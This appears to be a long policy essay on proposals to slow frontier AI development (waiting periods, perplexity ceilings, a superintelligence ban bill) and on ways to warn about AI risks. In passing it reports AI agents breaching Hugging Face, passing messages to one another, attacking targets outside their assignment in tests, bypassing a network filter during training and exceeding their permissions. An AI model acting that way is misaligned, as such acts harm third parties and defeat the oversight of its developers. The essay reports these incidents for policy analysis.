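In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The other was the breach at Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned with its makers' intentions than OpenAI's agents had been, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

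Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when others first proposed one, because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spend it on alignment.

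Amodei's plan had three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators continuous access, much like that of employees, and Anthropic committed itself only to this step, the one it could take alone. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so Amodei wants the US government to grant them a waiver. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He likened such a limit to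 the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thought it only just possible.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation on November 30. He proposed five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to test the models and submit to audits.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
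- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law would pace the frontier as a whole.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's CEO wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed. He also thinks a company should not escape liability for harm simply because it complied with the law. The FRONTIER Act already covers audits and evaluators, but neither that bill nor the Kill Switch Act contains a speed limit.

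Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end are mundane tasks that companies have used models for over many years, such as writing code that filters training data. At the other end, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and that successor would do the same. AI cannot do this yet, he says, but may be able to soon, and no company should let it. To draw a line between these extremes, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a developer could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the period much longer.

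Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the company was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

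### What a waiting period buys

The effect of a waiting period depends on how often it recurs and on what the developer does in the meantime. Suppose that all research stops during the wait. Then

total time = generations × (research time + waiting period),

where research time includes training. If a generation takes 30 days, six generations take 180 days with no wait, 264 days with Anthropic's 14-day wait, and 630 days with a wait of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's proposed range. A month per generation is short but not absurd. METR, the evaluation group that helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach, found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

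Under both Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's rule, developers could still use older models during the wait to work on the next generation. If the research takes the newest model 30 days and an older model works at half that speed, the older model does seven days' worth in a 14-day wait. That leaves 23 days' worth for the new model, so the generation takes 37 days instead of 44. In a 75-day wait, the older model finishes all the research in 60 days, before developers may use the new model.

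| Waiting period | Research stops | Older model at half speed | Older model at 90% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 days | 180 days | 180 days |
| 14 days | 264 days | 222 days | 188 days |
| 75 days | 630 days | 360 days | 200 days |

*Time for six generations, at 30 days of research each with the newest model.*

If the older model is nearly as good as the new one, even the 75-day wait adds only 20 days over six generations. Lengthening the wait doesn't help once the older model can finish its work within it. The table may slightly understate the delay from Amodei's proposal, because under a long wait the permitted model may fall two generations behind and work more slowly than the table assumes. Still, an agency that raised the wait from 75 days to 90 might slow a developer very little.

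Waiting periods have the most effect when research keeps getting faster. Suppose that each generation halves the research time of the next, from 30 days to 15, then 7.5, and so on. Without a wait, six generations take 59 days, and the total stays below 60 however many more follow. If research stops during the wait, a 14-day period raises the total for six generations to 143 days and a 75-day period raises it to 509, because no generation can take less time than the wait. Amodei's comparison of the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor suits this case well. But the protection again fails if older models are fast enough to complete a generation while the newest one waits.

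To get the full delay, a legislator would have to restrict research by older models too, or require a minimum interval between large training runs. Anthropic's six-week postponement is closer to a minimum interval, since it delays the next model whichever model does the research. But researchers can keep improving their methods during the interval, so the January run may produce a stronger model than a November run would have.

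The rule would also need careful wording. Amodei's waiting period covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by dividing one large advance into several small ones, none of them significant. The exemption for safety research is sensible, because the delay is meant to give that research time to catch up. But somebody would have to decide which work counts as safety, since methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful.

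### How much AI already speeds up Anthropic

How well an older model can replace a newer one depends on how much AI contributes to research. METR studied this inside Anthropic for about 11 weeks and published its findings on November 5. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered this figure very uncertain.

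These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a waiting period would slow research now. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, a company that had to go back to last year's level of AI assistance would work at a pace of about 1.2, a little over 60% of the present one. With a model only one generation old, it should work faster than that. On these assumptions, Anthropic's 14-day rule would delay six generations by a total of about a month at most, compared with 84 days if research stopped during each wait.

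METR's estimate of the overall acceleration could be too high or too low, and its own range runs from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff thought the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Individual productivity gains do not speed up the whole company to the same degree, partly because other steps still take time. However, METR saw signs that AI would soon make larger contributions on its own. It had seen no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, although it was not confident of this.

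Anthropic has set a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of its research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the company has already crossed it. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If he is right, a legislature has about as much time to put a speed limit in place as an ordinary bill takes to pass. But such extrapolations are imprecise, and METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret the data.

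### Too short, and hard to check

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day rule almost too inadequate for words. He supposes that Anthropic loses the ability to stop its own AI six generations after runaway self-improvement begins. Six waits of 14 days would then delay catastrophe by 84 days. Häggström considers this estimate generous, because he assumes no progress during the waits and suspects that fewer than six generations remain. In his view, someone on course to destroy the world has a duty to take any chance of delaying it, whatever competitors do. People in this debate call that position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

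Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also describes giving up six weeks as a substantial sacrifice when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google has not slowed down; it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

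Competition explains why Anthropic will not unilaterally wait 60 to 90 days, but it does not show that 14 days is enough. If Häggström is right about the danger, losing the race matters little, since the winner would die too. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers can make such systems safe while continuing to build them. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, says the November essay does not explain why Amodei believes they can, or how Anthropic would discover in time that they cannot. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, because the objection about authoritarian states would then no longer apply.

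Another complaint is that outsiders cannot check the delay. The public cannot confirm that Anthropic meant to begin pretraining in November, or that its researchers leave a new model alone for two weeks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful in its investigation. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

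Embedded evaluators are Amodei's answer, and he calls them the key to making any commitment on pace verifiable. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. An evaluator who can read internal records could probably tell whether anyone had used a new model during the 14 days, though it would be harder to judge whether a given experiment was safety work. There is also some evidence that evaluators will publish unwelcome findings. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated how fast its research was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*

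Mowshowitz accepts the principle but doubts that it works in practice. He says that companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, because they also have trade secrets to protect. He has similar doubts about Amodei's calls for risk assessments and audits. A developer could write one document to satisfy a reporting rule and run its business by another, and he points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53. To be effective, these measures would need a law that specifies who judges a report inadequate and what the developer must then stop doing.

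From the opposite side, the software entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei, who says a great deal about aligning AI, doesn't discuss aligning the officials who would control it. The waiting period is open to this objection because an agency with discretion to lengthen it substantially could turn a speed limit into an open-ended halt without a vote in Congress. A statute could reduce the risk by setting a maximum, or by requiring new reasons for each extension, as the FRONTIER Act would for emergency orders. Le Pogam also fears regulatory capture, though a waiting period would mostly slow the leading companies.

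### A ceiling relative to people

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the day Amodei's second essay appeared. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding even if its makers had aligned it perfectly. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

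At the first threshold, this demonstration would concern monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman chose it because more capable models have become harder to monitor. They also argue that without shared standards, a cautious company falls behind, and they say OpenAI's pause in September hurt its competitive position.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on AI capability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the post setting out the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. For now, the proposal is for AI companies to agree on standards. To turn it into law, a legislature would need to specify a measurement. The post describes perplexity, alongside other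 evaluations, as the most promising one.

### Perplexity and the law

A language model processes text in tokens, which are short pieces of words or code, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose a model predicts two tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/16, and its square root, 1/4, is the average probability per token (the geometric mean). Perplexity is the inverse of that average, in this case 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For N tokens with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, the formula is

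perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>.

OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity. With natural logarithms, which are usual in this field, the weaker model in the example scores 1.39 and the better one 0.69. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the company's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI says that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and that it began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics after upgrading to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.0, compared with about 2.7 for GPT-3.5.

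Perplexity has two advantages as a legal measure. A developer can calculate it repeatedly during pretraining and stop before the model reaches a limit, whereas many tests of ability require a finished model. It also reflects improvements in method, which a compute threshold misses. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, considers perplexity much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

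Microsoft's AI chief has objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and a competitor's model might do worse on that sample simply because its training data were different. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. If two models both give a passage a total probability of 1/16, but one splits it into two tokens and the other into four, their perplexities are 4 and 2, although they predicted the passage equally well. A regulator could solve much of this problem by scoring every model on the same secret texts and averaging over characters rather than tokens. It would have to replace the texts regularly in case they leaked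 into training data.

A harder problem would be that perplexity doesn't capture every gain in capability. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step before it answers makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they were released almost three years apart. A ceiling set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. A company that reached such a ceiling could stop improving its pretrained model and spend its money on the later stages of training.

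No one knows in advance which abilities will appear at which score. Pachocki says that the earlier jumps were not obvious beforehand, that OpenAI does not know what will appear in the next range, and that it may not be testing for the right things. He also expects ever smaller improvements in the score to bring ever larger leaps in ability as models approach the lowest possible score, whose value is unknown. A regulator might then have to set the limit to the second or third decimal place, where small differences in the test would decide whether a company had broken the law. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts a text, not how it compares with a person, so it cannot by itself implement a limit "relative to people".

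Researchers at Google DeepMind have objected that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate. This matters less for a ceiling meant to restrict ability, because a model can be dangerous without being truthful. Perplexity looks usable as a trigger that obliges a developer to stop and run further tests, as compute thresholds already trigger duties, but it would be a poor test of whether someone had committed an offence.

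The condition for raising the ceiling may be harder to settle than how to measure capability. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. A strict ceiling would become a permanent halt if researchers never found such a method, and it would hardly restrain companies if they could simply declare that they had found one.

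### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar unveiled on September 23, goes further than either company's proposals. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development above its compute threshold until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued safety rules. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

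After the pause, developers would have to submit plans to the department before development and obtain its approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board would give the department scientific and technical advice. The Sanders-Casar bill would thus shift the burden of proof to developers, who could not release a model until they had satisfied the government. The government can stop a model under the FRONTIER Act only after finding that it poses an imminent danger.

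Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, argued that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with confronting the problem but wanted a more measured approach.

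### Can a statute define superintelligence?

ABC News describes the prohibited system as one that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Roll Call's paraphrase of the first criterion adds "across domains". This addition makes a large difference to which systems would be prohibited.

A chess program that no human can beat exceeds human ability at one cognitive task, so a prosecutor could argue that it falls under the shorter wording. Adding "across domains" makes it clearly legal, but those words would also exempt a program that only designs viruses, however good it was at this. The part of the definition about destroying humanity might not cover the virus program either, because the program can design a pathogen but cannot carry out an attack. Sanders and Casar appear to have foreseen this gap, since their bill also bans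 systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

The wording is also hard to apply to a general model that surpasses experts in most fields but not all, such as one that is better than any human at science, programming and persuasion but poor at interpreting video. If "across domains" means all domains, the model is legal, and a developer could stay within the law by leaving one harmless weakness uncorrected. If it means most domains, someone has to list the domains and decide how to count them, including whether mathematics is one domain or twenty. The usual definition of superintelligence, which refers to nearly all cognitive tasks, has the same defect. This vagueness is tolerable in philosophy, but a company needs to know whether its next model will be legal.

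The disempowerment test does not depend on counting domains, which makes it the better safeguard against this model. But nobody can safely check by experiment whether a system could overthrow humanity, so a court would have to rely on experts' forecasts, which differ widely.

The third case is a system made of many weaker agents. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a future group might do what none of its members could do alone. A law that applies to each model separately would permit every member. A threshold on training compute wouldn't cover the group either, because running a thousand copies of a model requires no additional training. Congress could define a system to include all models that operate together towards a common goal. It would then have to decide who is responsible when a customer combines agents from several developers.

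Groups of AI agents also complicate the choice of which humans to use as the standard. A large team of agents may well outperform any single person, but so does a large team of people. A law that compares AI with an average adult may prohibit systems already on sale, while one that compares it with humanity's combined abilities might take effect only when it is too late to enforce. The best human expert in each field is a reasonable compromise, though a regulator would still need to test AI against those experts.

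The precursor characteristics, by contrast, may cover too much. They include the capacity to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Amodei says that current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable of significant deception, and Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. Depending on how the department interpreted these terms, the ban could apply to models that millions of people already use. Casar, however, says that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

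Vagueness matters more in a criminal statute than in a regulatory one. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it prohibits, and a defendant facing 20 years in prison would certainly challenge the law on that ground. Congress could reduce this risk by reserving prison for those who defy a clear order or train a model without approval, and by using the definition of superintelligence only to guide the department's decisions.

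The exact definition of superintelligence matters less if developers have to stop well before reaching it, as the pause and the approval process would require. This seems the best reply to the objection that nobody can ban what nobody can define. Officials would judge development plans, which they can question and amend, instead of asking a jury whether a finished system was cleverer than humanity. The bill should also let the department lower the compute threshold, so that developers with more efficient methods still have to apply.

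Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would instruct the new department to work with the State Department towards agreements that ban superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

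## Warnings to developers and between governments

None of these limits is law yet, so most people who think a developer is about to build something dangerous can do little except warn others. A complete warning has four parts: a sender, evidence, a receiver, and an action the receiver must take. A school fire alarm has all four. When it rings, teachers must clear the building, even if they suspect a prank. Most warnings about AI don't require the receiver to do anything.

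| Kind of warning | Sender | Evidence | Receiver | What the receiver must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Researchers and public figures | General arguments about future systems | Developers, governments, the public | Nothing |
| Employee's report under California's SB 53 | Staff who manage catastrophic risks | Inside knowledge | The employer or the authorities | The employer may not retaliate |
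| Outside evaluation | METR, the UK AI Security Institute | Tests and company records | The developer, sometimes the public | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Article 90 alert | The EU's scientific panel | Reasoned suspicion about one model | The EU's AI Office | Nothing, though it may investigate |
| US-China incident channel | Either government | Not yet defined | The other government | Nothing that either has made public |

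### Open letters

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the letter, signed this statement. It was easier for them to accept because it made no specific demands of their companies.

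Later appeals set goals that are easier to check. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and how to enforce those limits. Governments will almost certainly miss this deadline. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

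The *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025. It called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The Sanders-Casar bill is stricter because its ban has no such conditions for ending. Another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July 2026, two months before Amodei published his essay under nearly the same title.

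Letters like these rely on arguments about future systems, so a developer who rejects them has no specific fault to inspect or repair. Sam Altman similarly complained that the 2023 letter lacked technical detail about where developers ought to pause.

### Employees who speak out

Employees of AI companies have inside knowledge that outside signatories of open letters lack. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking and that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection. Those laws mostly cover people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the employees did not involve any. They asked companies to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and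 not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

California's SB 53 meets part of this request. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The activities do not have to be illegal. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

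But an engineer on another team who notices the same danger lacks this protection. The statute also sets the threshold for a catastrophe about as high as the FRONTIER Act would. An OpenAI employee who had seen agents leaving one another messages in May 2026 could have struggled to show that the danger was that large. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act, but it too leaves out dangers that break no rule. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect a wider group of employees. Such laws make it safer to send a warning, but they do not oblige anyone who receives it to stop a model.

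Some employees resign so that they can speak freely. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". ChinaTechNews dates the surge of public fear about AI to his departure, and notes that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for stricter regulation afterwards. It is hard to tell how much he influenced them, and Amodei gave other reasons in his essay.

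### Outside evaluators and the EU's scientific panel

Evaluators can supply evidence about a particular model or company, which the letters lack. METR did so when it found that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was accelerating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, tested OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, before release and with its cybersecurity filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

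AISI reported these figures on September 28, 25 days after OpenAI began supplying Astra to customers. The public version has filters that the tested version lacked, so the result does not prove that the release was a mistake. But the dates show how little power an evaluator has over the timing of a release. AISI tests models with the developers' cooperation and cannot order a company to wait. Evaluators who depend on a company for access also have a reason to word bad news carefully, though METR's reports suggest that they can still report it.

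Article 90 of the EU's AI Act gives experts a more formal route. A scientific panel of independent experts, created by the Act, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the developer. The Commission may then use its enforcement powers, after informing the board on which member states sit.

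An Article 90 alert comes closest to a complete warning, since it goes to a body that can act and triggers a known procedure. But the Commission "may" act on it, which means it can also do nothing. A small amendment would fix this by giving the Commission, say, two weeks to open an investigation or give the panel written reasons for refusing. The panel's experts would still not control the outcome, but the Commission could no longer ignore them without explanation.

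### The US-China incident channel

Warnings between states are also meant to keep an accident from looking like an attack. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and shut down a hospital's computers in Shanghai, Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to American servers and conclude that the US government was responsible. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a Beijing university, argues that governments that distrust each other could easily mistake such incidents for deliberate escalation. A Chinese scholar whose views appear in the newsletter aisafetychina shares this worry. She thinks a sweeping US-China framework is unrealistic and prefers narrow measures, such as joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents.

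The US and Chinese presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out chip export controls, the subject most likely to prevent an agreement. The US wanted the system to cover incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Within a week, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced that they had agreed.

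Their texts match closely. Both provide for a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The differences are in the details:

- The Chinese text keeps the term AI, although the White House said both leaders had agreed to use SI.
- In the American text the two countries "established" the dialogue, while in the Chinese text they agreed on its establishment.
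- The next exchange was due "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

None of this would cause much trouble in practice, but the texts share more serious gaps. Neither defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, or obliges the other side to respond. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would justify using the channel.

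The American and Chinese governments want different things from the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry favours global governance with the United Nations in a central role. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters that America would not slow down and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. He may find it hard to share nothing and still run a useful channel, because an honest account of an incident reveals something about what the model involved can do.

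Officials have disclosed little about how the channel would work. Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents and expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of talks was set for November 27, after a first round in September led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng.

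The specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about the threshold for an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country would probably trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had instead broken into a Chinese company and copied four code repositories, the incident would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold produces warnings while there is still time to act, but also many trivial ones.

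Triolo adds that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. This is an obstacle in the United States, because the reports California requires go to the state and Congress has not yet passed a federal equivalent. For several days in July, Washington could not have told Beijing whose agents were loose, because OpenAI did not know they were its own.

### Comparison with the Cold War hotline

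Commentators have likened the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The original was a teleprinter link that the two governments agreed on in June 1963, after messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Their memorandum specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a radio backup through Tangier, and the equipment at each end. It also required each government to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The US-China agreement has no public provisions like these.

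The hotline helped most when one side needed to explain a move that looked threatening. During the Six-Day War in 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and aircraft took off from an American carrier to investigate. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the aircraft were doing. A government could use an AI channel in the same way, to tell another government that an intrusion was an accident and that the developer was shutting the system down.

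A 1971 agreement added a duty to send warnings, which the 1963 memorandum had not required. Each country had to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war, and the country whose weapon it was had to try to make it harmless. A similar clause for AI could oblige each government to report an escaped system and order the system's developer to stop it. The US government would need a law like the AI Kill Switch Act to be confident that it could give that order.

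An AI alert would be harder to verify than a nuclear one. A government knows how many nuclear weapons it has and where they are, but it may not know which agents a company is running. The other side might also disbelieve the message, since a government that had ordered a cyberattack could call it a malfunction. To be believed, the sender might have to hand over activity logs, which could reveal trade secrets or flaws that others could exploit. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods depends on how well it protects such information.

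Channels between Washington and Beijing have failed before. The two governments held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recalls that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The talks did not continue after the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Politics has disrupted military channels too. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that China suspended talks on safety at sea in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then the House speaker, visited Taiwan, and that they resumed only in April 2024. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon.

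An AI channel would be least reliable in such a crisis, when a misunderstanding would do the most harm. The governments could make it more reliable by having technical staff exchange test messages every day, so that contact became routine and a refusal to answer would be noticed. They could also agree in writing to keep the channel open if other talks were suspended. The presidents' understanding in Shenzhen in November that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI is a poor precedent, because it does not appear in any written statement.

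### Whether warnings change what developers do

No leading developer paused after the 2023 letter. Its signatories included Elon Musk, who founded a competing AI company that year. The letter and the extinction statement may have had an indirect effect. Britain's prime minister responded publicly to the statement, held the first international AI safety summit five months later, and founded AISI at about the same time. Those steps produced better evidence for later warnings, but the British government was also under other pressure to take them.

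OpenAI paused some of its work several times in 2026. It stopped its prototype after the Hugging Face breach, and on August 18 it announced that it had suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, models learn by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on September 20 an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then, in a wider pause that September, halted other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. AP instead linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Both explanations may be partly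 right.

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions.

The contrast with 2023 suggests that developers respond more readily to evidence about their own systems than to general arguments, though such evidence is not always enough. In June, OpenAI's staff let the test continue despite a specific alert. Between June and August, the company suffered a public breach, after which it could no longer assume that such alerts were harmless. Warnings will not prevent the first accident if developers take them seriously only after one has happened.

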